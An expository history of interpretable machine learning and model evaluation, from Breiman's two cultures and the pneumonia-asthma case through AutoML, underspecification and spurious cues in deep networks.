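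Leo Breiman learned the limits of regression as a consultant in the 1970s, when he tried to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. He ran large regressions on more than 450 weather variables, selected some of them, added their squares and products, and selected again. The final model gave too many false alarms, and the project failed. In 2001 he advised finding the most accurate model first and then trying to understand why it worked.

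The British statistician David Cox wrote in a published reply that he preferred to start from a scientific question. He accepted that a black box might be best for short-term forecasts, where new cases resemble old ones. But people often want predictions for conditions the data don't cover, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by 10%. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

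Bradley Efron of Stanford made a different objection, that new methods always look better than old ones because researchers put more effort into tuning them and complicated methods are harder to criticise. He added that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. The blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* later characterised both replies as a call for causal knowledge. In *The Two Cultures*, written 20 years later, Robert Kass objected that Breiman had held statistical models to an unrealisable standard by expecting them to represent well-established mechanisms.

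Breiman agreed with Cox about predictions under new conditions. He replied to Efron that a model that predicts barely better than a guess is a poor guide to causes. Both points seem right, and they are compatible. Accuracy on held-out cases is good evidence about a model if new cases arise the same way as the old ones, but a practitioner can't tell from the score whether they will.

### The Netflix Prize

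Predicting film ratings came close to Breiman's ideal problem, since only the predictions counted. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars. The score was the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Netflix's system scored 0.9525, and the winning entry in 2009 scored 0.8567.

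Three teams had merged to produce the winner, which blended hundreds of models. Blending helps, as a forest does, because different models make different mistakes. But each model in a blend has its own code and settings, and changing one may mean adjusting the weights of all the others.

Netflix never deployed the full blend. It had already adopted two algorithms from an earlier entry of 107 models, and together they scored about 0.88, which achieved roughly three-quarters of the winner's improvement. Engineers had to rework even these two, because the code was built for 100 million ratings and Netflix had more than 5 billion. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on the system, wrote in 2012 that the full blend's further gain in accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. Netflix had also begun streaming films by then, so predicting DVD ratings mattered less.

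### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh asked whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods for predicting whether a patient would die in hospital. They used data on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, fitting the models to 9,847 patients and testing them on the other 4,352. Experts had chosen 46 predictor variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings.

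For each model, the researchers measured the share of predicted survivors who had died. The eight methods were within one percentage point of each other across the range they examined. Of the roughly 30% of patients a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. On this measure, the neural network had no great advantage over logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability.

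In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reported the comparison in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the 14,199 patients, the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02. On another data set the gap was much wider, with 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression.

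The wider gap apparently comes from a smaller group of 2,287 patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used these patients to predict death, intensive care or severe complications. Their best model was a neural network that also learned to predict related outcomes, such as the number of complications, which helped shape its hidden units. The logistic regression had 102 variables, which a stepwise program picked after an initial screening, all on the same 1,601 patients. Freedman's experiment with random numbers suggests that such a model may fit its own data too closely, so part of the network's lead may have come from comparing it with a weak model, as Efron warned. A regression with 102 coefficients is also hard to read.

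The researchers had hoped to test a model in a clinical trial, and the neural networks were strong candidates. But another method, a rule learner, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. According to Caruana and colleagues, the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. A model that recommended treating them at home would have taken away the care that had lowered their death rate.

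Nobody had found the rule inside the network, but the team reasoned that if the less accurate rule learner had picked up the pattern that asthma lowered risk, the network must have too. They could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The rule-based models had between 90 and 427 rules each, but a doctor could object to one rule without following the rest. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing one coefficient.

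Every patient in the large data set had been in hospital, but the model was supposed to predict what would happen to people at home. This is the kind of prediction that Cox had in mind. Testing did not expose the problem, because the asthmatics among the test patients had received the same urgent care, so a model scored better if it had learned the dangerous rule. It would probably have scored better on data from another hospital too. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which presumably wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care.

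### Editing the asthma term

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. Each f_j is a curve for one variable, and each f_ij is a surface for a pair. The method first fits the curves by boosting small trees. Nobody has to choose the shapes of the curves beforehand, and anyone can inspect them once they are fitted. The method then searches the residuals for useful pairs. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms including the 46 single variables.

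| Model | AUC on the 14,199 patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The readable models performed best, though by small margins. The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk, but this time a practitioner could edit it. If a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, the risk of death without an asthma term is 10%. An asthma term of −0.5 would lower the risk to about 6%. Setting the term to zero restores the 10%, and redrawing it at +0.5 raises the risk to about 15%.

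The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The AAAS conference talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the researchers now believe the 1990s network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower risk. They did not know this at the time because the rule learner produced no such rules. So the original decision to distrust the network looks sound.

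The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. The hospital database had recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had this value.

Editing a term takes medical knowledge and may well make the test score worse. No data existed on asthmatics sent home, so the height of the new curve was a matter of judgement. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal, because adding or removing a correlated variable and refitting the model can change the curves. If a practitioner deletes the asthma term, the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease may still carry the same effect.

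### The first tools for reading a black box

Other researchers kept the black box and tried to describe it. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, which extracts a decision tree from a trained network. It fits the tree to the network's answers instead of the original outcomes:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record its answers.
2. When too few cases reach a branch of the tree, generate artificial ones that belong there and run those through the network too.
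3. Choose the question that best separates the network's answers. It may take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
4. Expand next the branch with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), and stop at a chosen size.

Reach is the share of cases that arrive at a branch, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. On Craven and Shavlik's four test problems, the finished trees agreed with the networks on about 86% to 96% of new cases.

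High fidelity can hide a serious fault. If a network predicts death for 5% of patients, a tree that predicts survival for everybody has a fidelity of 95%. The tree may never have a separate branch for a small group such as asthmatics. It may also reach the same answers as the network in a different way. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS did not.

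Some practitioners weren't very concerned about whether their explanations matched their models. Breiman asked a computer scientist who managed money with large neural networks how he explained them to clients. The man said he fitted trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees, which "keeps them happy."

Breiman's own tool was permutation importance, which measures how much a model relies on a variable:

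I_j = (error after shuffling variable j among the cases) − (original error)

Breiman compared logistic regression with a random forest on data from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, and its largest standardised coefficients were for variables 7 and 11. The forest had an error rate of 12.3% and relied mainly on variables 12 and 17. A forest using either variable 12 or 17 alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better because they carried nearly the same information. Since the forest was more accurate, Breiman concluded that the variables it relied on were the more important ones. His conclusion is reasonable, but the difference in error between the two models amounts to about eight patients.

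Permutation importance gives the size of an effect but not its direction. For this, Friedman proposed partial dependence in the paper that introduced his version of boosting. To find the partial dependence at a value v of variable j, give every case that value, leave its other variables alone, and average the predictions:

PD_j(v) = (1/n) Σ_i f(x_i with variable j set to v)

In an additive model without pairwise terms, the partial dependence plot for a feature is exactly its curve f_j plus a constant. A partial dependence plot of the 1990s network would probably have revealed the asthma problem if the method had existed then. But a network's plot is only an average, and it can hide a group of patients for whom the effect is reversed.

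Correlated inputs cause worse trouble. Suppose four patients have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on two measurements, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal, and the outcome equals them too. Model A is f = x₁. Model B is f = 11x₁ − 10x₂. Both fit the data perfectly and give the same prediction for every patient with equal measurements, but their partial dependence on x₁ is very different:

| x₁ | Model A | Model B |
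|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −14 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 |

Model B's predictions for real patients all fall between 1 and 4. The value of 19 is an average that includes a nonexistent patient with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. Model B's curve for x₂ slopes steeply down, although x₂ and the outcome rise together in the data. Permutation importance has the same weakness because shuffling also creates impossible patients. Many uses of the later methods LIME and Shapley values have it too, for the same reason. The plots describe the formulas correctly, but they will badly mislead a practitioner who takes them as a description of the patients.

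### Whether accuracy needs complexity

Models A and B are a small example of what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same event. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 possible five-variable regressions, and many may fit almost equally well while implying that different variables matter. When Breiman trained one small network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. Researchers later studied a related problem, called underspecification, in much larger models.

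Breiman saw the existence of many equally accurate models as a reason not to believe any single readable one, and to average many instead. He wanted to learn how nature works, and a readable model may get that wrong. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws nearly the opposite lesson. She argues that when many models are equally accurate, at least one is probably simple enough to read, and that practitioners making high-stakes decisions should look for it. Her concern is that people know what a model will do to a patient or a defendant, and for that they only need to read the model in use.

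Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. She points out that a widely known diagram of the trade-off, from the American defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and is not based on data. In her work on power failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more. She also reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

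The dispute depends partly on what counts as readable. Caruana and colleagues also used 3,956 variables to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their additive model matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, and clearly beat logistic regression, at 0.752. The model had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can look at the few that matter most for one patient, but nobody is likely to check them all for another problem like the one with asthma.

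Rudin's case is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or letter means little on its own. Breiman's results on handwritten digits already showed this. A readable tree had an error rate of 17.1%, compared with 6.2% for a forest and 5.1% for a neural network designed for the task. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that researchers can build some interpretability into deep networks without losing accuracy, which is a more modest goal than a model whose every step a person can follow.

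Tests on tabular data mostly support her. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that forests and boosted trees still beat deep networks across 45 data sets of medium size, around 10,000 rows. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But black boxes are improving too. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a network that learned from millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. In its developers' tests, it beat carefully tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

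The 2005 pneumonia study argued that slightly more accurate predictions would probably improve care significantly because the disease is so common and costly. That holds only if the extra accuracy remains once doctors act on the predictions, and it would not have remained for patients with asthma.

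## Automated search for models and settings, 2012 to 2023

Practitioners who fitted a forest or a neural network in 2010 no longer chose its terms, but they still chose the type of model, the data preparation and the hyperparameters, such as the number of trees or the learning rate. Over the next decade, software took over these choices too. AutoML, short for automated machine learning, tries many combinations and returns the model that scores best on held-out data. The practitioner often has little besides that score to judge the model by.

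### One search inside another

AutoML runs one optimisation inside another. The inner one is ordinary fitting, which finds the parameters θ for given hyperparameters λ. The outer one compares the fitted models on separate data, called validation data, and picks λ:

θ*(λ) = the θ with the lowest error on the training data, given λ

λ* = the λ for which θ*(λ) has the lowest error on the validation data

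Ridge regression is a small example. It fits a line, but adds a penalty of λ times the squared slope to the sum of squared residuals. On the five points that the analyst fitted by hand, the slope becomes 9/(10 + λ), and the line still passes through the means. Suppose that two further readings, (1, 2.4) and (5, 5.6), serve as validation data:

| λ | Slope | Squared residuals, training | Squared residuals, validation |
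|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.13 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.72 |

A penalty of zero always looks best on the training data, because any penalty worsens the fit. The outer search therefore needs data that the inner search has not used.

Each step of the outer search requires a complete fit, which can take hours for a neural network. Practitioners used to try a setting, look at the result and decide what to try next. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) granted that this manual search gives researchers some insight into how the score depends on the settings, but objected that others could not easily reproduce the results.

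### Random search

The usual automated method was a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. With seven hyperparameters and four values of each, a grid needs 16,384 fits. Bergstra and Bengio proposed drawing the settings at random instead. Suppose a search covers the learning rate and a second setting that has no effect. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in its nine trials, while nine random trials test nine.

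"Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization" (2012) compared random search with grid search on small neural networks that classified images, using eight data sets. Random searches of 8 trials did as well as or better than grid searches that averaged 100 trials. Of the seven hyperparameters, between one and four mattered on any one data set. The learning rate always mattered, but which others did varied by data set, so a practitioner could not have designed one efficient grid for all eight.

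The chance of success is easy to calculate. If a share p of the settings is good enough, the probability that at least one of T random trials finds one is

1 − (1 − p)^T

The chance that at least one of 60 random trials lands in the best 5% of settings is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Reaching the best 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 trials. The formula holds for any number of hyperparameters, but it refers to the best 5% of the range that somebody specified. If that range contains only bad settings, the best one found will still be bad. Widening the range can also mean more trials are needed. When Bergstra and Bengio added options for preparing the data, they needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently, though with 64 they found better models than before.

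### Bayesian optimisation

Random search ignores what earlier trials have shown. Bayesian optimisation uses them to decide what to try next:

1. Train models with a few settings and record their validation errors.
2. Fit a second model, called a surrogate, that predicts the error for any setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Train a model with the setting that has the highest expected improvement.
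4. Add the result to the record and repeat until time runs out.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting would beat the lowest error so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the surrogate's prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

EI = (best − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (best − μ)/σ

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the best error so far is 10%. Setting A has a predicted error of 9.8% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and setting B has a predicted error of 10.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected improvement is 0.22 points for A and 0.57 for B, so the program tries B, although B will probably do worse than A. A person might also choose B, but would know the reason for the choice.

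Bergstra and Bengio had already tested this approach with two colleagues. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) reported that random search was unreliable for deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, while two methods based on expected improvement significantly beat the best published results on the hardest problems. The paper noted that people had traditionally done the tuning because they are efficient when only a few trials are possible, a limit that computer clusters had removed.

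### From settings to whole designs

In 2015 Matthias Feurer and colleagues published auto-sklearn, which extended the search to the whole pipeline, from data preparation to the final model. It could choose among 15 types of classifier, 14 ways of transforming the variables and 4 ways of cleaning the data, with 110 hyperparameters in all. The program started from settings that had worked on similar data sets and continued with Bayesian optimisation.

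Auto-sklearn also kept the models it trained during the search and combined them. Starting with an empty ensemble, it repeatedly added whichever model most improved the ensemble's validation score, and it could add the same model more than once. The practitioner therefore received a weighted average of several pipelines, each with its own data preparation steps. This average usually wasn't readable, even if it included a readable logistic regression.

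Neural architecture search automated the design of the network itself. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described the best-known early experiment in 2016. One network, the controller, generated the design of another as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. Software then trained the new network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used that network's validation accuracy as a reward to adjust the controller. The software repeated this for 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at a time. A later paper from the same group put the duration at 28 days, which would be about 61 years on a single processor.

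The winning design had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. That was 0.09 percentage points, or nine images, better than the best earlier network of a similar type. Zoph and Le could describe the design, which had many rectangular filters and connections that skipped layers, and they found that small changes made it worse. But nobody had chosen these features for a reason that a later engineer could look up. The elaborate controller may also have been unnecessary. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading architecture search method, on both benchmarks they tried.

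### The winner's score

A search that picks the highest score will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose that 1,000 settings all produce models with a true accuracy of 90%, and that a program judges each on 2,000 validation cases. By chance alone, each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or 0.67 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean:

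| Settings tried | Expected best score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 90% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 92.2% | 90% |

This is the same problem as in Freedman's simulation with random numbers, except that here the program chooses among whole models. The winner in this example is no worse than the others, so the practitioner loses nothing by using it. The harm comes from promising someone 92% accuracy or believing that the last 900 trials achieved something.

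Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected best score falls to about 91.1%. Even so, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot reported in 2010 that overfitting during model selection often had effects as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

The standard remedy is a third set of data, the test set, which the practitioner uses only once, after the search has finished. This removes the bias but doesn't establish which model was best. When several trials have nearly equal validation scores, choosing another of them could have led to a different test score. Bergstra and Bengio therefore reported an average of the test scores, weighting each trial by the probability that it was the best.

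Luck also affects which settings a search tries. Google's *Quasi-random search*, part of a guide to tuning networks, simulates small searches by resampling 100 trials of ResNet-50, a standard image network with an error rate of about 23%. Retraining it with the same settings and a new random seed, which sets its starting weights, might change the error by about 0.1 percentage points. Even with 20 trials, the difference between a lucky and an unlucky search is probably larger than that. If two methods are compared after one search each, the difference between them may therefore be due to luck.

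### Models the score cannot separate

An unbiased score does not identify which model the practitioner has. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect in a modern pipeline, and they wanted to know what happens when people use these models under new conditions.

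Two measurements that always equal each other and the outcome, as in the partial dependence example, can show how this happens. Suppose that they come from separate devices and that the model is f = a·x₁ + b·x₂. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Because the inputs are identical, gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Here are two runs with different starting values:

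| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a and b | 0.4 and −0.2 | −0.5 and 0.7 |
| Final a and b | 0.8 and 0.2 | −0.1 and 1.1 |
| Prediction when both devices read 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prediction when the second device fails and reads 0 | 3.2 | −0.4 |

Both models would get a perfect score on any amount of new data from working devices, because the score depends only on the predictions for the held-out cases, and both models make the same ones. A practitioner could find the difference here by reading a and b, but could not do so in a model with millions of weights.

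D'Amour and colleagues trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They compared the models' ordinary test scores with their results on stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary held-out data doesn't cover. A stress test might compare performance across groups of patients, use data from a different instrument, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The researchers tested production-grade systems for recognising images, analysing medical scans, processing language and predicting outcomes from health records. In every application, they found models with similar ordinary test scores but different stress-test results.

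The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was a different kind of fault from underspecification. The pattern was real, so almost any accurate model would have learned it, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. With underspecification, one seed may give a sound model and another a faulty one. The practitioner could keep the sound one and lose little or no test accuracy, but first has to think of the right stress test. AutoML doesn't apply such a test unless somebody adds it to the score. Bergstra and Bengio's search treated the choice among three random seeds as another setting and picked the seed by validation score.

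### Whether people trusted the results

Makers of AutoML tools worried that practitioners would not use models they had not built themselves. For *Trust in AutoML* (2020), Drozdal, Dass and colleagues first watched four computer science graduate students use commercial tools from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O. All four said they did not understand what the tools were doing, and one commented, "I have no idea what was done to the data."

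The researchers then showed 20 students with machine-learning experience two packets of screenshots from IBM's tool, which had built four models for a loan decision. The basic packet contained performance scores, charts and a table of the data. The fuller packet added either charts of each input's distribution or a diagram of how the tool had constructed new variables. Half the students saw the fuller packet first.

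| | Basic packet | Fuller packet |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The students' willingness to deploy the models rose from 15% to 80%, although the extra page did not improve the models. The page may have given them good reasons for confidence, but the study can't show this. The researchers measured understanding by asking students how far they agreed with statements such as "I understand how new features are generated by the tool", not by asking them to predict an output or find a fault. The result is good evidence that a chart or diagram increases confidence, but weak evidence that it increases understanding. A better test would be to hide an error in some of the models and check whether the extra page helped people reject those models and keep the others.

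The same students also sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by how much it mattered for trust. Performance scores came first. How the tool had split the data for training and testing came 24th, and how it had searched for hyperparameters came last. This is worrying because a score means little to someone who doesn't know whether the test cases were separate from the training data and how many models the tool compared to find the best one. Two participants said the hyperparameter search would matter more to them in research.

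Professionals were more cautious. Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *AutoDS*, gave 30 data scientists at a large technology company half an hour to predict heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Fifteen used AutoDS, an automated tool, and fifteen wrote code in a notebook:

| | AutoDS | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without an error | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Average AUC, error-free participants | 0.919 | 0.899 |
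| Confidence in own model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Typical errors were reporting the wrong measure or forgetting to set aside test data. Participants were less confident in the better models, and the notebook group's average of 3.3 includes seven people who reported wrong results. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effort of writing a model made people more confident in it.

The AutoDS group may have been right to hesitate, though. If a participant tested a model on a fifth of the patients, about 61 people, the standard error of the AUC would be roughly 0.04, twice the difference between the groups. The published significance test accounts for variation among participants but not for the small number of patients. The evidence that the tool helps avoid errors is much more convincing than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

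Trust in AutoDS as a tool rose from 2.7 to 3.5 after use, and all 15 participants said they wanted to adopt it. They could download the code behind each model, and seven edited it. Two improved the score, two made it slightly worse, and three abandoned their changes. Some edited the code mainly to check that the score changed as they expected. Such a check is a modest test of understanding, but a more demanding one than agreeing with a statement.

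### Automation that produces a readable model

Software can also search for models that people can read. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, use a black box to prepare the variables for a glass-box model. Their method, called SAFE, works as follows:

1. Fit a flexible model, such as boosted trees.
2. For each numerical variable, calculate the partial dependence curve and find the points where it changes level.
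3. Divide the variable into ranges at those points. For a variable with categories, merge the categories that the flexible model treats alike.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the new variables and discard the flexible model.

In one example using data on German borrowers, SAFE reduced a logistic regression from 49 parameters to 25 and raised its AUC from 0.78 to 0.79. A loan officer can read the smaller model and dispute its terms. A loan of 12 to 30 months adds 0.58 to the log odds, apparently of being a bad risk, a longer one adds 1.11, and being over 44 subtracts 0.54.

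One coefficient adds 0.96 for applicants labeled as having no previous credits or having repaid all of them, which makes them look much riskier. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported that the widely used version of these data had the wrong labels for several variables, including credit history. Under her corrected labels, these applicants are people with late payments or critical accounts. A practitioner who saw only the AUC would have had no reason to check the labels.

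Across 30 data sets, Gosiewska and Biecek found no statistically significant loss of AUC compared with the flexible models. That doesn't mean the loss was always small:

| Data set | Plain logistic regression | Tuned boosted trees | SAFE regression from those trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Phoneme | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Scene | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
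| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The readable model kept most of the black box's advantage on the phoneme and electricity data, but did far worse than logistic regression on the last two datasets. Since a simple formula had worked on those two, the conversion must have discarded useful information. The averages for German credit show that the improvement in the example came from one favourable split of the data. A practitioner should compare all three models before choosing, but SAFE shows that an automated search can end in a readable model.

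### How practitioners use AutoML

Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 AutoML users in mid-2022 for *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), mostly engineers and researchers in fields such as technology, healthcare and finance. Two called AutoML a "double black-box" because they could not follow either the model or the process that selected it. Five described ways of checking its results or the process behind them. One plotted how training, validation and test performance changed during each run. Another, at a financial company, compared new credit scores with those from an older model and became suspicious if they differed much, though this check would miss any fault that both models shared.

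Few of these practitioners handed a whole project over to AutoML. They used it for narrow jobs, such as tuning hyperparameters, or where moderate accuracy was enough. A health organisation in Kenya, for example, was satisfied with about 80% accuracy for its chatbot. People with less machine-learning experience relied more on whatever checks the tool provided, although AutoML's makers often advertise it to these users.

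The interviews are too few to show how common each practice is, and the options have changed since. TabPFN can make predictions for a small table without any search, and language-model agents now write and run experiments. But automated tuning is still standard in model building, and participants' objections were not mainly about accuracy. Several avoided AutoML in medicine, where they wanted a person to make the important decisions, and one said that if a model fails in 1% of cases, "you have no way to hold it accountable."

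## Explaining deep networks after training, 2013 to 2022

People who used AutoML often did not know how the software had chosen a model, but they usually knew what the model's inputs meant, such as the length of a loan or a patient's blood pressure. A deep network, a neural network with many layers, often starts from raw pixels or characters and learns its own features. In 2012 a deep network with about 60 million parameters won the leading image-recognition competition. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Practitioners soon used such networks widely, and from 2013 researchers published many methods for explaining their outputs after training. Careful tests of whether the explanations helped people find faults came several years later.

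### Faults without error messages

Faulty software often crashes or shows an error message, but a faulty network usually trains as normal and returns a score that may be slightly too low or misleadingly high. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a network that told birds from dogs. With clean training data, the network classified about 94% of the test pictures correctly. After they mislabelled a tenth of the training pictures, it scored 88%. Someone who saw only the 88% would not know whether to blame the labels, the learning rate or the difficulty of the task.

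In another version, all the birds appeared against a sky and all the dogs against a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network labeled 97% of them with the matching animal. It had learned the scenery, and would still have scored well on held-out pictures with the same backgrounds.

A practitioner can't find a fault in a deep network by reading its weights like regression coefficients, because the network's learned features have no names and depend on one another. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described similar entanglement in whole machine learning systems, where "changing anything changes everything". They called it a form of technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

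Suppose a sensor reads 10 degrees too low, and a model trained on its readings has learned to correct for this. If another team recalibrates the sensor, the model will still correct for the old error and its predictions will become wrong, even though neither team's code contains a mistake. The model may also be only a small part of what needs checking. Sculley and colleagues estimated that machine-learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out of general-purpose packages.

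### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they published ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but said they had also believed false theories. He wanted a firmer basis for systems that affect health care and public debate.

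Some of Rahimi's evidence came from an engineer's debugging story. Another team had changed how some internal routines in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, rounded numbers, and the engineer's error rate had jumped from under 25% to nearly 100%. Rahimi also discussed batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network and speeds up training. Its inventors had said that it worked by stabilising the distribution of each layer's inputs, but Rahimi complained that nobody really knew. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues destabilised those distributions after the rescaling step and found that their networks still trained about as well, so the usual explanation was probably wrong.

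Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also said a similar insistence on theory had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, despite evidence that they worked.

Networks have improved enormously since 2017 with little theory to guide them, which supports LeCun's view of progress. But his reply doesn't help an engineer whose network fails after a change in rounding. That engineer needs to know which parts of the procedure matter and why, and Rahimi was asking for simple experiments as well as simple theorems.

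### Horses and hospitals

A spurious cue is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. Their heat maps, which colour the pixels that contributed most to an output, highlighted a corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the data set had a tag there naming their source. The classifier no longer recognised the horse after the researchers removed the tag, and it called a car a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

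This classifier was of an older type, and the deep network in the comparison relied mainly on the horse and rider. But deep networks learn such cues too. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | Share of X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1.2% |
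| Indiana University | 1.0% |

A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from NIH's more than 99.9% of the time. A program that used only the hospital, rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as riskier than every NIH one, would have an AUC of about 0.86 on X-rays from those two places, because more than 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH.

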